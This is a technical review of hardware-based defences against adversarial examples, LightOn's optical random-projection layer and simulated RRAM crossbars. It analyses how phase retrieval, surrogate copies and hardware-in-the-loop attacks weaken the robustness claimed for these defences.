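1. An array of tiny mirrors imprints the input on a laser beam. Each mirror is either on or off, so the input is a list of ones and zeros.
2. The beam passes through a scattering medium, such as white paint containing titanium dioxide. Light from every mirror reaches every pixel of a camera by many different paths.
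3. The camera records the brightness at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255.

A light wave has a strength and a phase (its position in the cycle of the wave), and a complex number can represent both. Let $x_n$ be 1 if mirror $n$ is on and 0 if it is off, and let $U_{mn}$ describe how the medium changes light on its way from mirror $n$ to pixel $m$. The waves add up at the pixel, and the camera measures the squared size of the sum:

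$$y_m = \Big|\sum_n U_{mn}\,x_n\Big|^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = |Ux|^2$$

The entries of $U$ behave like independent draws from a complex normal distribution. The device accepts up to a million inputs and produces a similar number of outputs, so $U$ can have about a trillion entries and would take 8 terabytes to store. LightOn can use the device without measuring any of the entries.

The squaring makes $U$ harder to work out. If the camera recorded the wave itself, an attacker could turn on one mirror at a time and read off $U$ column by column. Because the camera records only brightness, turning on a single mirror gives the size of $U_{mn}$ but not its phase.

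### Training around it with direct feedback alignment

Engineers normally train a network by backpropagation, which passes the output error back through the layers and multiplies it by each layer's weights. This is impossible for a layer with unknown weights, so LightOn's researchers used direct feedback alignment (DFA), which skips that layer when passing the error back.

Suppose layer $i$ multiplies its input $h_{i-1}$ by weights $W_i$ to get $a_i$, then applies a function $f_i$. The two methods change the weights as follows, up to a step size:

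$$\text{Backpropagation:}\quad \delta W_i = -\big[(W_{i+1}^{T}\,\delta a_{i+1})\odot f_i'(a_i)\big]\,h_{i-1}^{T}$$

$$\text{DFA:}\quad \delta W_i = -\big[(B_i\,e)\odot f_i'(a_i)\big]\,h_{i-1}^{T}$$

Here $\delta a_{i+1}$ is the error signal from the layer above, $e$ is the error at the network's output, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. DFA replaces the signal from the layer above with the output error multiplied by a fixed random matrix $B_i$.

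During training, the weights gradually settle into an arrangement in which the random matrix's feedback signals point in a useful direction. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) showed that the method works at scale by using an OPU to compute the random feedback for a language model with 1.07 billion parameters. Training took about 20 hours, compared with two for backpropagation in the same configuration.

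In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021), Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues built the OPU into VGG-16, a standard image classifier. A picture goes through the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then through an ordinary layer whose outputs are rounded to bits. The OPU transforms the bits, and a final ordinary layer chooses the label. Backpropagation trains the final layer. DFA supplies the training signal for the layer just before the OPU, and backpropagation carries that signal back to the convolutional layers.

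### The white-box test

Cappelli and colleagues gave the attacker every part of the network except $U$ and tried two versions of 50-step PGD. One computed its gradients with DFA, as in training. The other used BPDA, replacing the rounding step with a smooth curve and $U$ with a second random matrix.

Neither worked well. On both datasets tested, CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, the OPU network was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate under attack than an ordinary VGG-16. At the largest attack budgets, the ordinary network's accuracy was zero, while the OPU network still did better than guessing. The two networks were about equally accurate on clean images.

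The BPDA attack was bound to be weak, because its second random matrix was independent of $U$. In the white-box tests the OPU had 512 inputs, and the cosine between two independent random directions in 512 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The gradient that reached the layers below the OPU was therefore close to a random guess. The result shows that gradients give little help to an attacker who has not tried to learn $U$.

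The DFA attack is more informative, since its feedback matrix has some relation to the trained weights. The weights can adapt to the random feedback during training, but they are fixed by the time of the attack, so the attacker can use only whatever alignment training produced.

The ordinary VGG-16 is also a weak baseline, because it had no defence, not even adversarial training. LightOn concedes in its follow-up paper that parameter obfuscation alone "falls short of adversarial training".

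### Query and transfer attacks

Query attacks use no weights, so hiding the weights shouldn't stop them. Cappelli and colleagues tried three, each allowed up to 15,000 queries per picture and a change of at most 8/256 to each pixel. Two of them, NES and bandits, estimate the gradient by adding random noise to the picture and measuring how the loss changes. The third, the parsimonious attack, shifts blocks of pixels up or down by the full 8/256 and searches for the most damaging combination.

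The parsimonious attack was the strongest. It succeeded on 100% of the pictures that the ordinary network had classified correctly, but the defence lowered this to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rate of NES by 5 percentage points and that of bandits by 10. On CIFAR-100, it reduced both by about one point.

At least 70% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures therefore still had adversarial examples within the budget. The network can be robust on at most 30% of those pictures, however well $U$ is hidden from gradient attacks.

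For these tests the researchers simulated the OPU on a computer, so the improvement can't come from secrecy or from anything peculiar to light. They looked for its source by removing parts of the defence one at a time. The ablation networks had a smaller layer than the one in the main test, so the sizes of the effects differ slightly:

| Part of the defence | Fall in success of bandits attack | Fall in success of parsimonious attack |
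|---|---|---|
| Rounding to bits alone | about 5 points | 20 points |
| Random multiplication alone | about 5 points | almost none |
| Both together | 20 points | 40 points |

Rounding makes the network's output change in jumps, as thermometer encoding does, so a small change to the image often leaves the output the same and doesn't help a query attacker improve the attack. The ablation doesn't show whether rounding removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find.

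Against transfer attacks, by contrast, the defence's whole benefit came from the training method. Cappelli and colleagues built adversarial examples on an ordinary VGG-16 and tried them on the defended network, which was 15 to 45 points more accurate than an undefended target on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 10 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. A network trained with DFA and no OPU resisted these attacks better than one with the OPU, and random multiplication reduced resistance. The researchers suggest that DFA leads a network to rely on different features of a picture, so attacks on features learned by backpropagation transfer poorly. An attacker could test this explanation by training a substitute with DFA too.

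In the abstract of the conference version, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2022) credit the training method with resistance to both query and transfer attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablation, in which DFA alone gave no protection against attacks that estimate gradients. The hidden values of $U$ do not explain the results in either version.

### Adding the layer to robust models

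Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, moved the OPU into networks that were already robust. They took nine models from RobustBench, kept the convolutional layers unchanged, and replaced the final classifier with

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_3\,|U\,\mathrm{sign}(W_1 x)|^2\big)$$

where $x$ now stands for the features from the convolutional layers, $W_1$ and $W_3$ are trained weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training the new classifier on clean CIFAR-10 pictures took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Robust accuracy under the four attacks of AutoAttack rose for all nine models, and only one lost accuracy on clean pictures.

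The gradient attacks again used BPDA with an unrelated random matrix in place of $U$, but this time the paper also includes a test that can reveal gradient masking. Cappelli and colleagues made adversarial examples on each original model and transferred them to the version with the OPU. They chart the transferred and direct attacks for each model and write that ROPUST improves robustness "even under transfer". The wording suggests that transfer was the harder test, which would be a sign of masking. That would be easy to explain, because the original model gives exact gradients and shares all its convolutional layers with the defended one.

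The ablations support this reading. Accuracy under the direct attack dropped sharply when the researchers let the attacker know $U$, and it also dropped when they removed DFA. But accuracy under transferred attacks hardly changed, whichever part they removed, so hiding $U$ helped only against an attacker who computed gradients through it.

Models with ROPUST resisted Square Attack better, but no part of ROPUST accounted for the improvement. Retraining a model's ordinary classifier on clean pictures gave the same improvement without an OPU. The improvement therefore can't count in favour of the optical layer. Cappelli and colleagues don't explain what caused it.

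### When the attacker knows part of U

ROPUST goes further than most papers on hardware defences in attacking its own secret. Cappelli and colleagues modelled an attacker who has recovered an imperfect copy of the matrix,

$$U' = \alpha U + (1-\alpha)R$$

where $R$ is an unrelated random matrix and α runs from 0 (no knowledge) to 1 (full knowledge). They also varied the share of columns for which the attacker knows anything. If the entries of $U$ and $R$ have the same spread, the correlation between $U'$ and $U$ is

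$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}}$$

which comes to 0.24 for α = 0.2, 0.71 for α = 0.5 and 0.95 for α = 0.75.

Robustness fell suddenly, rather than steadily, as the attacker's knowledge increased. Cappelli and colleagues acknowledge that in this model "only a crude knowledge of the parameters seems sufficient". This is to be expected, because PGD can work with rough gradients over many steps.

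They reply that real attackers don't recover $U$ that accurately. Phase retrieval methods, which recover $U$ from brightness alone, look for a matrix that reproduces the device's outputs. Such a matrix may predict the outputs well and still differ from $U$. When they placed a leading retrieval algorithm on their chart, it fell in a region where ROPUST was still more robust than the original models.

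This reply is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker has no use for $U$ itself. The attacker needs the gradient of the output, which is

$$\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_n} = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\Big(\overline{(Ux)_m}\;U_{mn}\Big)$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. Now multiply row $m$ of $U$ by a phase factor $e^{i\varphi}$. The factor appears once as it is and once conjugated, so it cancels. The outputs stay the same and so does the gradient. Taking the conjugate of the whole row has no effect on them either. A retrieved matrix can therefore look unrelated to $U$ entry by entry and still give a perfect attack.

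The same holds more generally. For inputs of zeros and ones, each output is a sum of fixed terms for single mirrors and pairs of mirrors:

$$y_m = \sum_n |U_{mn}|^2 x_n \;+\; 2\sum_{n<k} \mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{U_{mn}}\,U_{mk}\big)\,x_n x_k$$

Turning on mirrors one at a time and in pairs would reveal every term, so two matrices that give the same output for every input must have the same terms, and hence the same gradient. A copy that matches only approximately, or only on some kinds of input, gives a less accurate gradient.

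The attacker has to use the retrieved matrix throughout, including for $(Ux)_m$. Combining the true value of $(Ux)_m$ with the retrieved matrix elsewhere mismatches their phases and scrambles the gradient. ROPUST describes replacing the transpose of $U$, which carries the error backwards, with the retrieved matrix. If Cappelli and colleagues did so without first aligning the phases of the rows, their chart makes retrieval look much less dangerous than it is.

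Optics researchers routinely work with matrices that match only the outputs. *High-fidelity near-diffraction-limited projection through scattering with reference-less transmission matrix* (2024) fitted a matrix to measured brightness, then used it to find inputs that project a chosen image through a scattering medium. An attacker has much the same task, but the target is a wrong label instead of an image.

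### What it costs to recover U

The first LightOn paper argued that the weights can be retrieved, but too slowly and imprecisely to matter. For about 10⁴ inputs and 10⁵ outputs, it gave retrieval times of 72 minutes for a relative error of 32% and 19 hours for 8%. Both figures are based on a method from *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues, 2019), which LightOn's co-founder Laurent Daudet co-wrote.

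The method turns phase retrieval into a problem of locating points on a map. At any one camera pixel, the wave produced by an input is a complex number, which can be drawn as a point on a plane. The brightness produced by the difference between two inputs is the squared distance between their points. The procedure is:

1. Choose about 20 inputs as anchors and measure the brightness for each one and for the difference between every two.
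2. Use these distances to draw a map of the anchors. The map may be rotated or mirrored, which is the harmless ambiguity described above.
3. Send in many known test inputs and locate each from its distances to the anchors, much as a phone can work out its position from its distances to several masts.
4. Solve a system of linear equations for $U$, since both the inputs and the complex outputs are now known.

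Test inputs with a suitable structure make the last step fast, and the computation grows as $MN\log N$ for $M$ outputs and $N$ inputs. Gupta and colleagues ran the method on a real OPU through LightOn's public cloud service. It took 6 minutes for a 65,536 × 4,096 matrix, while the previous best method took more than three hours and an older one would have taken days.

Their measurements also show that the figures in the LightOn paper need correcting. The 72 minutes were for a matrix with 196,608 outputs and 16,384 inputs, which has about three times as many entries as the rounded sizes imply. The 32% was the error in a picture that Gupta and colleagues reconstructed from its scattered light using the matrix, not the error in the matrix itself. That error also depends on the number of camera pixels per input. For 1,024 inputs, it was 10.2% with 32 pixels per input and 6.2% with 128.

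The 19 hours appear to come from multiplying 72 minutes by 16, on the rule that halving the error takes four times as long. That rule is about precision, but the error used here doesn't measure how precisely $U$ is known. Even if the matrix itself had been 32% off, α would have been about 0.75, which is better than "crude knowledge".

The more serious problem is the size of the layer. The network in the white-box tests, like the models in ROPUST, used 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. With the rounded sizes that Cappelli and colleagues give, the scaling rule implies

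$$72\ \text{min}\times\frac{8{,}000\times 512\times \log 512}{10^5\times 10^4\times\log 10^4}\;\approx\;12\ \text{seconds}$$

for the lower precision, and about 3 minutes for the higher one. The sizes that Gupta and colleagues actually measured give even shorter times:

| Matrix (outputs × inputs) | Time to compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 × 1,024 | 58 seconds | Measured |
| 65,536 × 4,096 | 6 minutes | Measured |
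| 196,608 × 16,384 | 72 minutes | Measured |
| 8,000 × 512 (the layer tested) | 4 to 6 seconds | Scaled from the smallest and largest measured cases |
| 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 | 3 weeks | Scaled from the largest measured case |

The last two rows are extrapolations that ignore fixed overhead, memory and the time to collect the measurements. With 20 anchors and the settings Gupta and colleagues used for small matrices, a layer with 512 inputs needs roughly 31,000 projections. That takes under two seconds at the 20,000 projections per second they quote for the device, or a minute and a half at the 340 per second Wang and colleagues give for full resolution. Cappelli and colleagues add that calibration signals use a lot of memory, and that the camera and mirror array limit the precision an attacker can reach. These limits matter most for the largest layers. Even with them, the tested layer is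 unlikely to resist an attack for hours.

A larger layer would help, but less than a longer key helps a cipher. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it, while doubling the number of mirrors only slightly more than doubles the work of retrieval. An attacker can also recover the rows of $U$ separately, and so divide the work among many computers.

Researchers have also worked on retrieval for years for reasons unrelated to attacking classifiers, because it helps them see through tissue or optical fibres. In *Single-step transmission matrix retrieval for fast imaging through multi-mode fibers*, Ancora, Dominici and colleagues (2021) used about a tenth of the computing time of iterative methods, and fewer measurements. In *Efficient reference-less transmission matrix retrieval for a multimode fiber*, Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2023) recovered a 2,286 × 8,192 matrix in 125 seconds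 on 32 processor cores. That is slower for its size than the OPU result, and their equipment could control the phase of the incoming light, which the OPU's mirrors can't do directly. The recovered matrix predicted the correct brightness even before they corrected its phases.

LightOn's own research has since weakened the protection that squaring gave. Ohana, Hesslow and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Optical Random Projections Without Holography*, obtained linear outputs from the device by combining several brightness measurements, a step they describe as "computationally trivial". Ruben Ohana was also an author of both defence papers. A simple identity shows how this can work. For a fixed reference input $r$ that shares no mirrors with $x$,

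$$|U(x+r)|^2 - |Ux|^2 - |Ur|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{Ur}\odot Ux\big)$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$, so an attacker can again probe the matrix one mirror at a time. In practice, the light from one mirror may be too faint for an 8-bit camera, so patterns with many mirrors on would work better.

All these methods require control over the bits that enter the OPU. An attacker who can only submit pictures to the complete network and read its labels can't choose those bits, so $U$ is well hidden from them. But Cappelli and colleagues present the device as protection even when the attacker has taken over the host computer. Such an attacker could send the OPU any calibration pattern and record its outputs.

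### Training a copy

An attacker could also skip phase retrieval and train a differentiable copy of the layer. The form of the layer is public, so the copy can compute $|Vs|^2$, where $V$ is a matrix of adjustable complex numbers. The attacker sends random bit patterns $s$ to the device, records the outputs, and adjusts $V$ by gradient descent until the copy's predictions match them. Each of the 8,000 outputs depends on 512 complex numbers, or 1,024 real ones, so a few thousand patterns might be enough if the noise is low. The attacker could then use the copy in place of the layer in a BPDA attack.

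Designers of optical networks already do this to train their own networks. *TRON* (2026) describes a trainable optical network built around a scattering medium and fits a "digital twin" of the optics to random pairs of inputs and outputs. The twin contains a transmission matrix and a small neural network that models the noise. It is trained once for each task and then supplies approximate gradients throughout the optical network's training.

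This is good evidence that the copying step is practical, but it doesn't show that an attack would succeed, because training can tolerate poor gradients, as DFA shows, and the hardware differs from LightOn's. However, the sudden drop in ROPUST's robustness suggests that an attacker wouldn't need a very good copy either. A simple experiment is still missing, which is to train a copy on a real OPU and run PGD through it against the defended network.

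### Changing the light

Cappelli and colleagues propose countering retrieval by changing the light, for instance its wavelength, which replaces $U$ with a new random matrix. The owner could do this regularly and retrain only the classifier above the OPU, leaving the attacker with an outdated copy.

This makes the secret replaceable, an improvement on a fixed chip. But the attacker has the advantage in timing. Training the whole ROPUST module took about ten minutes, and although retraining only its last layer should be quicker, the estimates above suggest that retrieving $U$ takes seconds to minutes. An attacker with enough access to measure $U$ once can probably measure it again after each change. The new wavelength must also be far enough from the old one, since similar wavelengths scatter in nearly the same way. Neither LightOn paper reports an attack on a network before and after such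 a change.

An attacker can also fool the network without knowing $U$. A white-box attacker knows all the layers below the OPU and can compute the 512 bits that enter it. If the attacker alters a picture of a cat until it produces the same bits as a picture of a dog, everything after that point will be identical, and the network will label the cat as a dog whatever the values in $U$.

The match needn't be perfect. For a random matrix of this kind, the correlation between the outputs for two bit patterns $s$ and $s'$ is

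$$\frac{(s\cdot s')^2}{(s\cdot s)\,(s'\cdot s')}$$

on average, where $s\cdot s'$ counts the mirrors that are on in both. If each pattern turns on 256 mirrors and they share 230, the outputs have a correlation of 0.81. This property makes random projections useful in machine learning, since similar inputs remain similar. It also tells the attacker which changes will matter without revealing a single entry of $U$.

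The number of bits an attacker can flip within the budget has to be measured by experiment. It is probably large in an ordinary VGG-16. It should be smaller in the ROPUST models because their convolutional layers have been through adversarial training, but that improvement would come from the training, not from the OPU. Changing the wavelength offers little defence against this attack, because the layers below the OPU stay the same and the altered picture still produces the dog's pattern.

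### What became of the device

No outside group appears to have published an attack on either defence. This is weak evidence of their strength, because few people had a reason to try. The OPU was installed in France's Jean Zay supercomputer, which Tom's Hardware's *EU Announces World's First Integration of a Photonic Co-Processor in HPC* lists as 105th in the world at the time. But in 2021, the year of both papers, LightOn turned to large language models and kept the hardware as internal research. In *Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*, the slides for a December 2025 talk, Daudet (2025) describes LightOn's business as language-model software for companies and places the optical work "back to the lab". Recent lab work has used the hardware to train networks, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

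## Simulated analog crossbars and the attacker who obtains the hardware

LightOn added its optical layer on purpose, but an analog crossbar distorts a network's arithmetic whether or not its designers want it to. In 2020, groups at Purdue and Yale suggested that this distortion protects the network against adversarial examples. When the Purdue group tested the protection against an attacker who has the hardware, most of it disappeared.

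### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. In resistive memory (RRAM), a cell stores a number as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. To multiply a list of inputs by a matrix of weights, the circuit applies input $i$ to row $i$ as a voltage $V_i$. By Ohm's law, the cell that joins row $i$ to column $j$ passes a current of $V_i G_{ij}$, where $G_{ij}$ is its conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that enter a column add up, so column $j$ delivers

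$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}$$

For example, if two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts and their cells in one column have conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens, that column delivers 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 microamps. All columns work at once, so the array multiplies the inputs by the whole matrix in one step. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into digital numbers.

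### Why the product comes out wrong

The formula holds only if the wires and the surrounding circuits have no resistance. Suppose all $N$ cells in a column are fully on, each with resistance $R_{\text{on}}$, and their current leaves through a further resistance $R_{\text{sink}}$. The cells act as parallel resistors with a combined resistance of only $R_{\text{on}}/N$, so the column loses this share of its current:

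$$\frac{R_{\text{sink}}}{R_{\text{sink}} + R_{\text{on}}/N}$$

With a sink resistance of 500 ohms, a column of 64 cells at 100,000 ohms each loses 24%. A column of 32 such cells loses 14%, and one of 64 cells at 300,000 ohms loses 10%. Large arrays of low-resistance cells are therefore the least accurate.

With resistance alone, the crossbar would still multiply by a matrix, though not the intended one. The cells add an error that depends on the input, because their current does not rise in proportion to the voltage. *GENIEx* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2020) uses a cell model in which the current grows as $\sinh(V/0.25)$, a curve that gets steeper as the voltage $V$ rises. At 0.5 volts, such a cell passes 81% more current than it would if the current kept rising at its near-zero rate.

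To capture both effects, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated the circuit for many combinations of voltages and conductances, then trained a small neural network to predict the ratio of ideal to actual current in each column. The prediction is deterministic, so the same picture always produces the same wrong products. A real chip, such as the phase-change memory chip of Lammie and colleagues, also adds fresh noise on every run. The simulation has no such noise for EOT to average, so the attacker only has to learn a fixed function or find a device that computes it.

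### What each attacker knew

In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) ran ordinary image classifiers on three simulated crossbars. They describe each crossbar by its non-ideality factor, the average fraction by which its output falls short of the ideal. The last three columns of the table give accuracy without an attack.

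| Hardware | Cell resistance when on | Non-ideality factor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate digital | – | 0 | 92.44% | 71.42% | 69.56% |
| 64 × 64 crossbar | 300,000 ohms | 0.07 | 90.35% | 63.89% | 65.20% |
| 32 × 32 crossbar | 100,000 ohms | 0.14 | 90.42% | 62.44% | 64.90% |
| 64 × 64 crossbar | 100,000 ohms | 0.26 | 88.34% | 55.48% | 62.50% |

The most distorted crossbar lowers clean accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. Roy and colleagues did not retrain the networks to recover the lost accuracy.

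They tested attackers with different knowledge:

| Attacker | Knows the weights | Sees the network's scores | Sees its internal values | Has a crossbar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hardware, black-box | No | From the digital version | No | No |
| Ignores the hardware, white-box | Yes | From the digital version | From the digital version | No |
| Uses the hardware, black-box | No | From a crossbar | No | Yes, perhaps the wrong one |
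| Uses the hardware, white-box | Yes | From a crossbar | From a crossbar | Yes, perhaps the wrong one |

The attack labelled "white-box" in the second row is actually a transfer attack between two closely related models. The attacker builds adversarial examples on an accurate digital network and then tries them on a distorted copy.

### What happened when the attacker used the crossbar

The white-box attacker in the last row runs a hardware-in-the-loop attack. For each of 30 PGD steps:

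1. Run the altered picture through the crossbar and record the values at every layer.
2. Compute the gradient from those values as if every multiplication had been exact.
3. Change the picture along that gradient and repeat.

This attack is BPDA, with the crossbar as the component whose gradient the attacker approximates. The surrogate-model attack requires less access. The attacker trains three substitute networks on the scores the target returns, then runs PGD on all three together.

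On CIFAR-10, the most distorted crossbar gave these accuracies:

| Attack | Digital network | Crossbar, hardware ignored | Crossbar, hardware used |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD, ε = 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| White-box PGD, ε = 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| Surrogate models, ε = 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

At 1/255, the crossbar appeared to add 35 points of robust accuracy, but 26 of them disappeared when the attacker used the same hardware. At 2/255, hardly any of the gain was left. The high scores in the middle column were also unremarkable, since in the same test at 1/255, rounding the input picture to four bits scored 55.29%, and stochastic activation pruning, which Athalye and colleagues had already broken, scored 64.26%.

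Even the remaining 9-point gain at 1/255 is doubtful, because the attack used exact multiplication in its backward pass. The simulated crossbar is a small neural network, so an attacker who has it could compute gradients through the distortion. Roy and colleagues did not try this, so 28.84% is best read as an upper limit.

The surrogate attack reduced the crossbar network's accuracy to 1.27%, compared with 18.91% for the digital network. The gap may have arisen because the second set of surrogates were better substitutes, rather than because the crossbar made the network more vulnerable. The same examples also reduced the mildest crossbar to 1.95%, although that crossbar differs little from digital hardware and had kept 17.15% against the earlier surrogates. Testing the second set's examples on the digital network would settle the question. Either way, this attacker needed only scores from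 a crossbar, not access to its internal currents or the network's weights.

### A wrong crossbar model can be worse than none

Roy and colleagues also let the white-box attacker use the most distorted crossbar to attack networks that run on the other two. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, the results went in opposite directions:

| Target crossbar | Attacker assumes digital hardware | Attacker uses the most distorted crossbar |
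|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.07 | 17.56% | 43.45% |
| Factor 0.14 | 46.12% | 31.78% |
| Factor 0.26 (correct match) | 54.98% | 28.84% |

Against the mildest crossbar, an attacker who used the wrong hardware model did worse than one who used no hardware model. The 17.56% figure comes from the paper's table. The paper's text gives 0.60% for the same comparison, but the table lists 0.60% under ImageNet.

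The non-ideality factors suggest that an attacker does better with the model whose hardware has a factor closer to the target's. The mildest crossbar, at 0.07, is closer to digital hardware, at 0, than to the attacker's crossbar, at 0.26. The middle crossbar, at 0.14, is slightly closer to the attacker's. Three crossbars are too few to establish a rule, and a single average can't describe the whole distortion, but the results are consistent with this explanation.

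A defender can't rely on the attacker choosing the wrong model, though. An attacker who is unsure which is right can submit examples made with each. The mildest crossbar would then keep at most 17.56% accuracy, less than the undefended digital network keeps. The surrogate attack was also much less sensitive to a mismatch. Surrogates trained on the most distorted crossbar left the other two with 1.95% and 1.45% accuracy.

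### Examples that only just work

The crossbars did best against Square Attack. With ε = 4/255 and 1,000 queries, accuracy was 9.29% on the digital network and 71.18% on the most distorted crossbar. Square Attack uses no gradients, so Roy and colleagues infer that the hardware gives real robustness by changing the network's outputs.

But the attacker had sent all those queries to the digital version, then moved the finished pictures to the crossbar. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its examples lie just past the boundary between two classes, and a small distortion can move them back across. Four-bit rounding had the same effect and kept 75.85%.

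When the attacker queried a crossbar directly, Roy and colleagues allowed only 30 queries per picture because emulating the hardware was slow. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 66.60% on the matching 32 × 32 crossbar and 67.50% on the digital network. Thirty queries are far too few for a serious Square Attack, since 1,000 queries at half the ε reduced accuracy to 9.29%. But the crossbar showed no benefit even in this weak test.

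The same problem affects a proposal to make every chip slightly different. The converters that read a crossbar's output have small manufacturing errors, which differ between chips but stay constant in each one. Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, simulated these errors and retrained the network's weights separately for each chip. This restored most of the accuracy lost to them and gave every chip its own version of the network.

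They then attacked one chip and tried the resulting pictures on another. The attacked chip's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, while the second chip's stayed at 62% to 65% with one network design and 85% to 87% with another. An attacker who read out a chip's weights without knowing its converter errors still didn't have a complete copy. Attacks made from such weights left the first design 83% accurate on the chip with the largest errors and 51% accurate on the chip with the smallest.

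Huang and colleagues used only the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Examples made this way are likely to transfer badly between chips, so PGD, which can use the whole budget, would be a fairer test. An attacker could also buy several chips and average their gradients, applying EOT over chips instead of over runs. So far, the experiment shows that differences between chips can stop one fragile set of pictures from working on every chip of the same model, but these differences don't protect a chip that the attacker can use directly.

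### Adding the crossbar to adversarial training

Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, ran adversarially trained networks on the two more distorted crossbars. On the most distorted crossbar, these networks lost 10.3 points of clean accuracy on average and 20 in the worst case, compared with an average of 6.4 for ordinary networks. Tao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the later layers, where adversarial training leaves the signal weaker relative to the hardware's errors.

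In white-box tests, the crossbar generally helped only when the attack's budget was larger than the budget used in training. For a ten-layer network trained at 2/255, the most distorted crossbar lowered accuracy from 69.42% to 66.26% under attack at 2/255 and raised it from 16.20% to 27.79% at 8/255. Tao and colleagues see an opportunity here to design the training and the hardware together. Their own figures for CIFAR-10 suggest a simpler option:

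| Network and hardware | No attack | PGD, ε = 2/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 2/255, digital | 84.55% | 69.42% | 16.20% |
| Trained at 2/255, most distorted crossbar | 75.98% | 66.26% | 27.79% |
| Trained at 6/255, digital | 75.22% | 67.25% | 37.69% |

Training against larger perturbations on digital hardware gives 10 points more adversarial accuracy at 8/255 than adding the crossbar does, with almost the same clean accuracy. The crossbar does worse even though its attacker knew nothing about the hardware, while the digital network's attacker knew everything about that network. Tao and colleagues did not test an attacker who used the crossbar.

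They tested whether the benefit came from noise in general. They added random Gaussian noise to each layer of a digital network, with the same average and spread as the crossbar's errors, and got about half the crossbar's gain. We would expect this from a fixed distortion, because the crossbar shifts the network's answers in a consistent way that depends on the picture, while independent noise partly cancels out.

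### When the better-informed attack does less damage

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) reached a more optimistic conclusion in the Yale study, *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They modelled the crossbar's resistances and a 10% random spread in the cells' conductances, and they report that networks were more than 10 to 20 points more robust on crossbars than in software.

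Their measure is "adversarial loss", the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack. It favours networks with low clean accuracy. A network that drops from 90% to 5% loses 85 points, while one that drops from 70% to zero loses only 70 and counts as more robust. In their experiments, larger crossbars had both lower clean accuracy and lower adversarial loss, so at least part of the reported benefit may be an artefact of the measure.

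Comparisons on the same crossbar avoid the problem, because the clean accuracy is the same. On the 16 × 16 crossbar at ε = 8/255, PGD examples made on the software network reduced accuracy by 75.29 points, but examples made on the crossbar reduced it by only 71.97. The attacker with more knowledge did worse, which is a common sign of gradient masking. Increasing ε from 2/255 to 32/255 added only about 2 points to the accuracy loss from examples made on the crossbar. This may also reflect masking, although it could mean that few correct answers were left to lose.

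Bhattacharjee and Panda themselves attribute the defence to gradient obfuscation. Yet their simulation represents the faulty crossbar as an altered matrix of weights, and an attacker who has that matrix can compute exact gradients through it. The shortfall therefore points to a problem with the attack, such as badly chosen steps or a loss function that has become flat. *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, 2021), a later paper from the same group, repeats these results and concludes that running a network on hardware "guarantees better adversarial robustness". The results can't support a guarantee, because the informed attack was the weaker one.

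### Turning the chip's faults against it

VADER, an attack by Lv, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, uses the variation between memory cells to find better perturbations. The attacker knows the intended weights and measures how the chip's cells deviate from them. The attack then has four steps:

1. Make an ordinary adversarial example with PGD.
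2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the intended network and the gradient $g'$ of the network with the measured faults.
3. Find the pixel where $g_d = g' - g$ is largest. Changing this pixel should do most to bring out the effect of the faults.
4. Adjust the chosen pixels along $g_d$, adding more if necessary, until the network is wrong or ten pixels have changed.

In simulation, VADER made adversarially trained networks misclassify nearly 100% of inputs, whereas they still classified many correctly under plain PGD. However, VADER changes up to ten pixels on top of the PGD perturbation, and the published algorithm sets no limit on the size of those changes. To check whether that explained the result, Lv and colleagues gave PGD the same ten pixels but chose them with $g$, which contains no information about the chip. This helped only slightly, so knowing the faults mattered. VADER's examples disturbed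 the faulty network's internal values but barely affected those of the fault-free network, so they probably work only on the chip they were made for.

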